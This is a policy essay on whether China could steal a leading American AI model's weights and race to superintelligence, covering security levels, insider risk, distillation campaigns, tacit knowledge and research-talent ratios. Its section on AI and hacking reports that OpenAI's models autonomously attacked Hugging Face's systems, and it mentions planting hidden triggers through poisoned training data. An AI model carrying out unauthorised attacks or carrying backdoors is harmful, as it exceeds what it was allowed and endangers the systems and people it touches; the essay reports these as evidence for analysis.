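It is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Training data has to come in from outside, and nobody has a reliable way to find attacks that a capable adversary has hidden in it. The AI chips on sale also lack some of the protections that SL5 requires, and chip makers take years to add them.

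This is why the task force wants companies to start now on buildings, chips and vetting. A company that has prepared should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, while others would need longer. The security professionals whom Dean polled at AI security workshops broadly agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. They reached some consensus that it would take more than six months even if the government made it a top priority. Dean forecast that getting there from SL3 would take about 12 months.

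SL5 also limits what a company can do with its model. SL5 requires a network with no outside connection, so the company can't sell access to a copy kept there. If it wants to sell the model as well as use it for research under SL5, it has to keep a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure, and a thief could steal that copy instead.

### Why secrets are harder to guard

The measures that protect weights are much less effective at protecting algorithmic secrets. Dean assumes that the most important secrets from a month of research fit in about 10 kilobytes of text, and treats the loss of one kilobyte as a breach. Dean says one kilobyte is about a million times less data than the 2 terabytes of weights, but it is two billion times less. If an enclave let out 1 kilobyte per second, the weights would take 63 years to leak, but a breach of the secrets would take one second.

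Secret methods may leak without crossing a network. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its researchers have to know the methods to use them, and they write code, send messages and talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts, who worried more about people than about computers. Participants said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which modern language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

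The more people who know a company's secrets, the more likely it is that at least one of them is a spy. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with access to the important secrets are working for the other side, which is roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If 200 employees have access, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a rate of 1%, it is 87%. To get the chance below 10% at the lower rate, the company could share its secrets with only about 20 people. An automated researcher might eventually make such a small team practical, but a company needs far more people to build the automated researcher.

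At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have researchers work only at approved sites, restrict their travel and provide living quarters on site. The experts disagreed about some of the physical measures. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded rooms and similar measures were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

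Since secrets cost so much more to protect than weights, a developer may reasonably decide to guard its weights far better. A state could then no longer get an automated researcher the fastest way, by stealing the weights, and would have to use stolen secrets to build its own, which would take longer.

### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known, publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. None seems to have become public in the year since.

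RAND's 2024 report counts at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that permanently leaked. It cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how hard it is to break into a developer. They do show that a company cannot recall weights once they have leaked.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and that 80% of such thefts would still be secret. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 26%.

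States also may not have tried very hard yet. Until recently, a stolen model would have been out of date within months, so they had less reason to risk a major operation to steal one.

The closest thing to a theft in 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but kept from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people from a private online forum got access the day it was announced and used it regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that they still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

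This was unauthorised use. According to public reports, the users never held the weights, and Anthropic could cut them off. The case is still embarrassing because a few hobbyists got into a model that the company considered too dangerous to release and apparently used it for two weeks. They look more like RAND's lower-level attackers than a state. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have been involved, which supports the experts' worries about insiders.

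The largest known campaigns have used distillation. Fox News reported that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House accused China in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, complained that these let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

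On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. According to CyberScoop, they saw the scale of the effort as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

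The companies collected text that the models had produced and still had to train their own models on it, so this is not weight theft. RAND's 2024 report lists distillation among the threats to weights, but only because it covers mimicking a model as well as copying it. The campaigns are better evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models than that anyone in China can break into an American data centre. They may even suggest that the companies had no stolen weights to use instead, though a state that had the weights might not share them.

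### Whether AI helps the thief or the defender

RAND made its estimates in 2024, when hacking still took skilled people. AI models can now do some of it alone. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks). Barry points out in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested leading models could do this.

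The attack did not target a leading developer's weights, so it does not show that a model could steal them. But RAND's scale uses budgets as a measure of attackers' skill, and a budget is a poor measure when a model can supply the skill.

AI helps defenders too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI let the company analyse the attack in hours instead of the usual days, fast enough to keep up with the attacker. Hugging Face first tried leading models through their makers' commercial services, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the companies named in the September advisory. An AI developer would not have this problem, since it can use its own best model without such restrictions. It can also use that model to search its own systems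 for flaws before a rival has one as good.

In the short run, AI that is good at hacking helps a state trying to steal weights more than it helps the company guarding them. The state can use a better hacking model as soon as it has one. The company can use AI to fix its software quickly, but getting a shielded building, a new generation of chips or properly vetted staff takes much longer. The advantage may reverse in the longer run, because even a very good hacker can do little against an isolated enclave with a tight limit on outgoing data.

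AI also changes who can attempt a theft. It gives weaker states and criminal groups skills they lacked, while the most capable states, whose expertise was already years ahead of the public's, mainly gain the ability to run more operations. This matters for AI security generally, but less for the argument about China, which was already among the strongest attackers.

If an automated AI researcher arrives in 2027 or 2028, as the forecasts suggest, it will probably arrive before its developer can reach SL5. In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, while its developer is still at SL3. The security professionals Dean polled strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who go to AI security workshops may worry about theft more than most people, but little public evidence contradicts them. A developer that keeps the model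 in-house, limits outgoing data early and lets few people near the weights might hold out against standard operations. If the developer instead runs the model in ordinary data centres and sells access to it, a top-priority operation by a leading state would probably succeed.

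## Whether China would steal the weights and race

Even a state that could steal the weights might decide not to. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal them, and then to race, once its leaders understood what superintelligence would mean. His forecast combines three claims. Plenty of evidence supports the first, that China wants American AI technology. Much less supports the second, that it would make stealing a research-capable model a top priority, and less still supports the third, that it would then race to superintelligence with little caution.

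### What China already takes

Lohn (2026), who leads a Georgetown University team that studies AI and cybersecurity, described China's record of acquiring technology to a congressional commission on 30 April in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. Chinese hackers targeted the American government and its defence contractors more than twenty years ago, in attacks known as Titan Rain, and took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. Lohn remembers some optimism around 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met, that China might agree to stop hacking for commercial gain, but hears less of it today. China also buys data from brokers, recruits foreign experts and sometimes coerces researchers into returning to China.

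Some of this already involves AI. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips, in what Toner says was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips and run the distillation campaigns that American agencies complained about in September. Toner warns against attributing Chinese progress only to theft, because Chinese AI scientists are innovative.

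Lohn nevertheless calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed", because China doesn't seem to share the American fixation on having the very best model. American companies want the most capable system, whatever it costs, while Chinese companies want their models to be widely used, so they give away ones that are cheap to develop and good enough for many purposes. This takes customers from American companies and weakens the influence the United States would have as the world's main supplier.

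China also avoids depending on American technology. It blocks American AI services, and as of April it had bought none of the AI chips the US government had recently allowed it to buy. Lohn suggests that China's leaders fear a supplier could cut them off in a crisis, or that a foreign model could carry its designers' views or a hidden trigger. American researchers have found that 250 documents in the training data are enough to plant such a trigger.

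Stolen weights would solve one of these problems, since the owner couldn't switch them off. Hidden triggers would still be a worry, especially in an automated researcher, because it would help build all its successors. But Chinese companies have trained their models on American models' answers despite this worry. It would probably make China test a stolen model carefully and might delay its use, but it seems unlikely to prevent the theft.

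### Whether one model would come first

Wanting American technology doesn't necessarily mean mounting the kind of operation that RAND's top security level is meant to stop. Lohn thinks China had little reason to steal AI models until recently, when the best ones became useful for hacking. Claude Mythos Preview was unreleased when he testified, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. Anthropic also held a list of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would interest any intelligence agency.

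The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* makes a similar argument about models that companies use internally, including those that do AI research. It predicts that Beijing will want them for software engineering, scientific work, military uses and hacking. China could have any of these motives without believing in an intelligence explosion. It might steal a model for its hacking ability and only later discover how good the model is at AI research.

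Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes a less urgent Chinese strategy, which he calls "fast follow", in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. By his account, which comes mostly from personal conversations, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips. Until then it accepts that its models will be somewhat worse and tries to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots sooner than the United States does. He argues that a government that believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would not be so relaxed about being a year or two behind. If the leader reached superintelligence in that time, the follower's robots would matter little.

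This is a good reason to doubt that China would start a crash programme, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would steal the weights. Alexander's version of the strategy relies on smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. A fast follower steals routinely, but it would have less reason to use its best people and methods on a single model.

China's leaders also don't have to be convinced of an intelligence explosion for a major operation to make sense. Suppose they see a 10% chance that an automated researcher would be worth $100 billion to China, and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing. If the operation has a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $5 billion, which is five times the $1 billion budget of RAND's strongest attacker. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out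 the risk of retaliation and the loss of methods that the spies were saving for other targets.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has pointed out that the same argument applies to the United States, which would steal a leading Chinese model if the positions were reversed. This seems right. American officials have traditionally distinguished spying for national security from stealing secrets to help companies, but that distinction would not rule out taking an automated AI researcher, which matters to national security as well as to companies. They would also want to know what China had, especially if they suspected that its developers were keeping strong models private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers may well "have things privately that are really, really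 good".

So far the United States has had less to steal, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If Greenblatt is right, though, we should expect any capable state, whatever its government, to steal the weights if it is behind and thinks the model matters enough. China is behind and very capable, so the main uncertainty is how much its leaders think is at stake.

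### What Chinese officials and developers expect

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China recognizes the importance of AGI (artificial general intelligence) by mid-2026. There was little sign of this when the scenario was published in April 2025. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions from the first few days. Many left out the race with the United States and the theft of the weights. The most prominent article, by the outlet 新智元, included a timeline but removed everything about China from it. Most of these pieces had few readers, and the scenario's website stayed accessible to Chinese readers. The study suggests that this may mean the government did not yet consider AGI a security priority, although cautious writers could equally have made the cuts.

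By March 2026, AGI was in China's Five-Year Plan. The plan encourages work to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and treats this as separate from building large general-purpose models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian notes that AGI is absent from the plan's executive summary and that officials still care more about deployment. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

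Other official statements fit this description. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026), who heads a state research academy, calls AI development a strategic question for China, but cites a new round of industrial change as the reason. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials who want AI throughout the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer. The scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's AI bubble to burst, according to the introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy*.

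The heads of Chinese AI companies sound more like their American counterparts. In an autumn 2025 speech quoted in the newsletter High Capacity, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AI would go beyond human-level ability to a superintelligence capable of "iterative self-improvement". *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told a state-backed forum in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year and that there was already a practical path to it. By November, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

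However, they don't always mean what an American developer would mean. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists expect AI to improve itself by acting in the physical world, through robots and sensors, and learning from the results. That is far slower than software writing better software. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one goal among several. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That belief would make an automated researcher attractive as cheap, skilled labour, but it would not make losing the race seem like a catastrophe.

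Speeches are also a poor guide to what the laboratories are doing. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai that reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither described its work as recursive self-improvement. Automating research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so a Chinese laboratory could get quite far towards an automated researcher even if no one in Beijing has decided to race.

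### Whether Chinese views changed in 2026

The clearest sign of a change came in mid-November, when the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the idea at the centre of Aschenbrenner's argument has reached the Party's own publications.

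It is hard to tell how much the year's AI results in mathematics had to do with this. The *Qiushi* article came after many of them, but Wu and Luo were talking about self-improvement before the summer. In August, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina Finance, introduced readers to Situational Awareness and said that early forms of recursive self-improvement had appeared. It cited Claude's writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and tests of how well models automate AI research. Progress in coding and research is therefore at least as good an explanation as the mathematics.

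The draft export controls of 16 October are weaker evidence that China would steal the weights and race than they look. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that they cover chip design and large computing clusters as well as AI models and agents. A government that restricts the export of its best models clearly thinks they are valuable, and presumably thinks the same of other countries' models. But Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any specific country. The list also includes solar technology, which has nothing to do with an intelligence explosion, so ordinary industrial policy explains the list well enough.

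Chinese technologists took self-improving AI more seriously by the end of 2026 than they had in early 2025, and some officials had started to as well. There is still no good public evidence that the leadership expects a software intelligence explosion within a few years. The leadership's view could change quickly, partly because of what Americans say. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as central to the December debate over which technology the United States should withhold from China. Chinese officials can follow that debate and learn which technology Washington considers most valuable.

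### Whether China would race with little caution

There is some reason to expect Chinese developers to be reckless. Graylin and colleagues found that the leading laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of following government rules, which mainly concern security and politically sensitive content. The laboratories' priorities largely left out the risk of losing control of an AI system. Several people at the conference argued that laboratories short of compute are more likely to cut corners. A laboratory with a stolen automated researcher and too few chips to run it would have that incentive, because any chips it used for safety tests would be unavailable for research.

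Most official Chinese statements, however, favor caution over racing. Xi spoke about AI safety at the July conference, and one leading safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". In February the People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush into disaster, and warned against letting AI development become an arms race. Several of China's best-known computer scientists have signed international statements about AI risks, most recently one on AI-driven attacks (Tsinghua AIR, *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

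Such statements are easy to make, and China has been making them while it is behind. Its present strategy of cheap, open models and wide deployment is also partly a response to having too few chips to compete for the most capable model. Qian argues that each country imagines a future of AI that suits what it already has. A stolen automated researcher would change what China has, and its leaders might then find a software race much more appealing than they do now. Their current restraint is therefore not strong evidence of what they would do after a theft.

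The evidence that China would race recklessly is still weaker than the evidence that it would steal the weights. A theft needs only a decision by an intelligence service and its superiors, and China has made many such decisions before. To race to superintelligence, the leadership would have to move scarce chips away from the uses it now favours, based on a theory that its own journal has just described as a threat to human survival. It might well do so if it thought the United States was about to win. Otherwise, it would be more likely to let its laboratories use the stolen model for the work they were already doing.

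## How a stolen model changes the value of research talent

The third premise is that a stolen model would replace the researchers China lacks. Aschenbrenner gives this claim one parenthetical paragraph in the China chapter of Situational Awareness. It needs more support, because thieves have often stolen a design and then been unable to build it without the people who knew how.

### Why stolen designs often disappoint

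These thieves lacked tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to copy. It compares Germany's naval rivalry with Britain before the First World War with China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. China had advantages that should have made copying easier, including foreign investment, open trade and cyber-espionage. But as Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) in an interview, China had been working on the necessary type of jet engine since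 the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in a decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers couldn't work out why.

Stolen designs leave out many of the details that matter. An impurity in a turbine blade or a small error in a cooling hole can cause a disaster. The skill needed to avoid such mistakes is spread over many people, so kidnapping one key engineer wouldn't help much. Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors concluded that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", as quoted by War on the Rocks.

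Soviet atomic espionage is a harder case for this view, because the theft clearly helped. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a drawing of the plutonium bomb, its dimensions and a full account of its design. They tested a copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway says in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation (*David Holloway's Interview*) that Soviet physicists could have managed without the intelligence, though more slowly. For instance, they learned from it that plutonium tends to fission spontaneously, which they could not discover themselves because they had no samples.

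Even so, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi think this was partly because the Soviets had to develop the necessary skills from scratch. It's hard to say how much of the delay this explains, because the Soviets were also short of materials. In August 1945 they did not know where they would get their uranium. Official figures from 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved in the project, most of them in mining, prospecting or construction.

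Two other cases separate skill from materials somewhat better. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes Livermore, which the United States set up in 1952 as its second weapons design laboratory. Its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower holding the device. Livermore was testing new designs, though, so this wasn't purely a failure to copy. In the second case, Pakistan reportedly received blueprints from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme. He concludes that lacking tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it more expensive, slower and more likely to fail in its early stages.

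AI companies have tacit knowledge too, which researchers call the "recipe". It covers model size, data mix, training approach and many small tricks. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about recruitment in China, people learn the recipe through expensive trial and error, and rivals get it by hiring them. After Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, ByteDance quickly made breakthroughs in models that handle more than text, and these became the basis of its video generator, Seedance. Some candidates give away their team's methods in job interviews.

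Still, AI methods seem to spread much faster than skill at building jet engines. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. So even a thief with only the recipe would probably face a shorter delay than the history of weapons suggests.

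### Why a stolen researcher is different

A blueprint is useful only to people skilled enough to follow it, but an automated AI researcher would have the skill itself. Stealing one would be more like acquiring the staff of Los Alamos than the description of the bomb that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. The thief could also run as many copies as its chips allowed.

Anyone who copies an AI model's file gets its research skill, even though the model's developer could not write that skill out as a set of instructions. This makes the model an exception to a definition of tacit knowledge by Spinardi and MacKenzie, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. They define it as knowledge that people haven't put into words or symbols, and which "therefore" can't be effectively stored or transferred by entirely impersonal means. The "therefore" holds for people, because a skill that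 nobody can write down stays with whoever has it.

Dennis gives an example from biology that fits better than the bomb. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, so a laboratory now needs only a trained operator. A thief who stole the written method in the early days would still have needed a skilled technician, but one who stole a machine today would not. However, the machine does only one job, and to replace a researcher, a model would have to do nearly all of the researcher's work.

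The weights also don't contain everything a company knows. Its staff remember which ideas failed last year, why a piece of code looks odd and which results to distrust. A model can use this knowledge only if the company has included it in the training data or written it down for the model to read.

Companies are increasingly writing down what their experienced staff know. Lohn told the congressional commission that businesses are reorganising their institutional knowledge so that AI agents can use it. Lohn gave the example of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which is difficult to build even with stolen designs. Keeping it running takes decades of experience that, until now, existed only in the minds of teams of engineers. As companies digitise more of this experience, hackers can steal more of it.

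Lohn's point was about business in general, but it probably applies even more to AI developers, which use agents heavily. An agent that runs an experiment can record its instructions, the result and the reason for dropping an idea. A thief who took these records as well as the weights would get much of the company's experience along with the model's skill. The records are text, so they would also be much quicker to copy than the weights. Carter's rule may still be true, but it protects a company less when more of the company's knowledge is written down.

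### From a ratio of people to a ratio of chips

To illustrate the effect of a theft with made-up numbers, suppose the leader has 1,000 top researchers and the rival has 250. The leader builds an automated researcher as good as one of these researchers and has enough chips to run 100,000 copies. The rival has enough chips for 10,000 copies, but no model to run unless it steals one.

| | Leader's researchers, human and AI | Rival's researchers, human and AI | Ratio |
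|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 250 | 4 to 1 |
| After automation, no theft | 101,000 | 250 | 404 to 1 |
| After automation and theft | 101,000 | 10,250 | about 10 to 1 |

The leader's advantage in research labour grows a hundredfold if the model is not stolen. After a theft, the ratio of the two sides' research labour almost exactly matches the ratio of their chips, and the number of human researchers hardly matters. Even if the rival had started with 1,000 researchers, the final ratio would be about 9 to 1.

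In this example, the rival is further behind after the theft than it was before anyone automated research, because the leader's advantage in chips is larger than its advantage in people. The gap in progress would be smaller than these ratios, which measure research labour, because experiments also take compute.

After the theft, one more human researcher is worth very little to the rival. A new hire who would have added 0.4% to its research labour before the theft now adds about 0.01%. With 1% more chips, the rival can run another 100 AI researchers, so it should spend its money on chips instead.

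Poaching loses value in the same way. If the rival lured away 100 of the leader's researchers before automation, the ratio would fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. After automation and the theft, it would fall only from 9.9 to 1 to 9.7 to 1. A poached researcher might still bring useful secrets, but the rival could also have its 10,000 AI researchers look for the same methods.

The leader would also need fewer researchers. It could take half of them off secret work and lose only about 0.5% of its research labour. It could then limit its secrets to a small group, though by then the rival might already have the model.

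The main effect on immigration policy is on timing. Lohn recommends visas and a more welcoming climate to attract foreign researchers and keep them in the United States. In the example, extra researchers matter far more before automation than after it. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, several years after many forecasters now expect research to be automated. Visas for people who can start work immediately are therefore the most urgent. The forecasts could easily be wrong, though, so it would be unwise to give up on students.

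### How short of researchers China is

A stolen model that can automate AI research is most valuable to a country with few human researchers. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Western companies had much of the key talent, but China's position has improved since then. According to a study by the think tank Carnegie China, covered in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share of top AI researchers working in China grew from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share working in the US fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

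Much of this growth comes from people who never left China. Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026) describes a study from Stanford and the Hoover Institution, which found that China now produces researchers for its leading models who have never trained, worked or published abroad. Other scientists are returning. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts 1,409 scientists of all kinds who returned to China in 2022, compared with 31 in 2004. More than half of all returnees in that period came from the United States. Liu's *The returnees* (2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are also returning.

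China has had much less success attracting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers.

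American companies also pay more. Epoch AI put junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American figure is still about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The gap may be closing. 华尔街见闻 reports that ordinary researchers at Chinese companies now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million yuan the year before.

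China is no longer short of AI researchers in general. It may still be short of people who have run very large training projects, since few companies have enough chips to give anyone that experience. One headhunter told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large-scale pretraining effort. A recruiter at ByteDance said the company's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names. Recruiters have some reason to exaggerate how rare their candidates are, but even a few times that number would be small when split among several competing companies.

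This makes the third premise narrower than Aschenbrenner's version. A stolen model would add to China's already large supply of researchers, but it would fill the real gap only if it could manage a very large training run. A model that had helped build its own successor might well be able to do this, especially if the thief also had the developer's records.

Theft may also become more attractive as fewer people move between the two countries, because a country that can no longer get tacit knowledge by hiring people has more reason to steal it. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher named Li, who expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students, mid-career engineers and young entrepreneurs find it harder. Li said that "the tacit layer" stops moving as a result.

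### Whether judgement stays scarce

The example with 101,000 researchers treats people and AI models as interchangeable, which they aren't yet. In METR's and Epoch AI's tests, current models did badly on work that calls for judgement. If a stolen model has the same weakness, people will have to choose its research projects and notice when its work is unproductive.

Suppose each human researcher can usefully direct only 20 copies of the model. The leader's 1,000 researchers can then direct 20,000 copies, and the rival's 250 can direct 5,000. Both sides have chips left over, so the number of human researchers again limits how many copies each side can put to use.

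| AI researchers one person can direct | Leader's total | Rival's total after the theft | Ratio | What one more hire adds for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21,000 | 5,250 | 4 to 1 | 21 researchers |
| 50 | 51,000 | 10,250 | 5 to 1 | 1 researcher |
| 100 or more | 101,000 | 10,250 | about 10 to 1 | 1 researcher |

In the first row, the ratio is back to 4 to 1, as it was before automation. The theft has multiplied the rival's research labour by 21, but the rival is still short of human researchers. A good researcher is now worth 21 times as much to the rival, because each one puts 20 idle AI researchers to work. Poaching 100 people from the leader would again bring the ratio down to about 2.6 to 1.

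In the second row, the leader has chips for 100 AI researchers per person, while the rival has chips for only 40. If a person can direct 50, the rival can use all its chips, but the leader can use only half of its own. A shortage of human judgement therefore limits the leader first, and the ratio of its working AI researchers to the rival's is half what it would be if the models needed no direction.

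Nuclear weapons design gives some reason to expect human judgement to remain valuable for a long time. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level. Its laboratories wrote simulation programs up to a million lines long and ran them on the world's most powerful supercomputers, but the designers insisted to Mackenzie and Spinardi that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement.

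This comparison has limits. Experienced designers are not neutral about whether a computer could replace them. More importantly, their programs predicted what a given design would do but did not come up with designs or learn from failed ones, while AI models already do some of both.

A model that could replace the best human researchers would by definition have good judgement, so the objection is mostly about which model the rival steals. If it steals one that codes brilliantly but chooses projects badly, the first row of the table applies, and its own researchers will become more valuable. If it waits and steals a model with better judgement, its researchers will matter much less. Forecasters who extrapolate the recent trend in research taste expect such a model in 2027, but they have the least direct evidence for that ability.

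### Who would put a stolen model to work

Even if a stolen model has excellent judgement, the thief needs people to write or adapt the software that runs it, get it working on different chips and rebuild the tools it used at the company that trained it.

China has people who can run a stolen model. Its leading companies already train and run large models of their own, and running a finished model is easier than training one. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in the 1940s. Holloway emphasises that it had built up a strong community of physicists before the war, so it had people who could use what its spies sent back. A country without such people would gain much less from the same theft.

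Secrecy would make a stolen model harder to use. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic bomb project, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. They credited his scientific intuition, and many learned only decades later how much had come from spies. A state with stolen weights might also want to hide them from most of its own engineers. But it would struggle to explain an unfamiliar and unusually good model running on thousands of chips, so it would have to tell more people or use the model on a smaller scale.

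Once the first copies are running, they can help with the remaining work by rewriting software, testing it on new chips and searching for the causes of errors. Models already do this sort of checkable work well. The rival therefore needs skilled people mainly at the start, and probably not many.

The thief would also want to poach different people. An engineer who had spent the past year keeping the stolen model running would be more useful than a famous researcher with good ideas. Such engineers attract less attention than star researchers and presumably cost less to hire, so a developer that watches only its stars may overlook the employees the thief most wants.

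### What researchers are worth just before automation

AI researchers' pay has risen, which suggests that AI is not yet replacing them. In 2025 Meta offered competitors' researchers pay that could exceed $100 million in the first year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios also cited a WIRED report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said such reports were false. But OpenAI's chief executive and one of Anthropic's founders confirmed that Meta was making large offers.

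Fortune (2025) observed that AI companies advertise their technology as magic, but that it could not yet "entirely perform its magic on itself". More than a year later, after AI had taken over most of the coding at leading companies, Hale (2026) reported that Anthropic's monthly wage cost per employee was more than $100,000, or more than $1.2 million a year.

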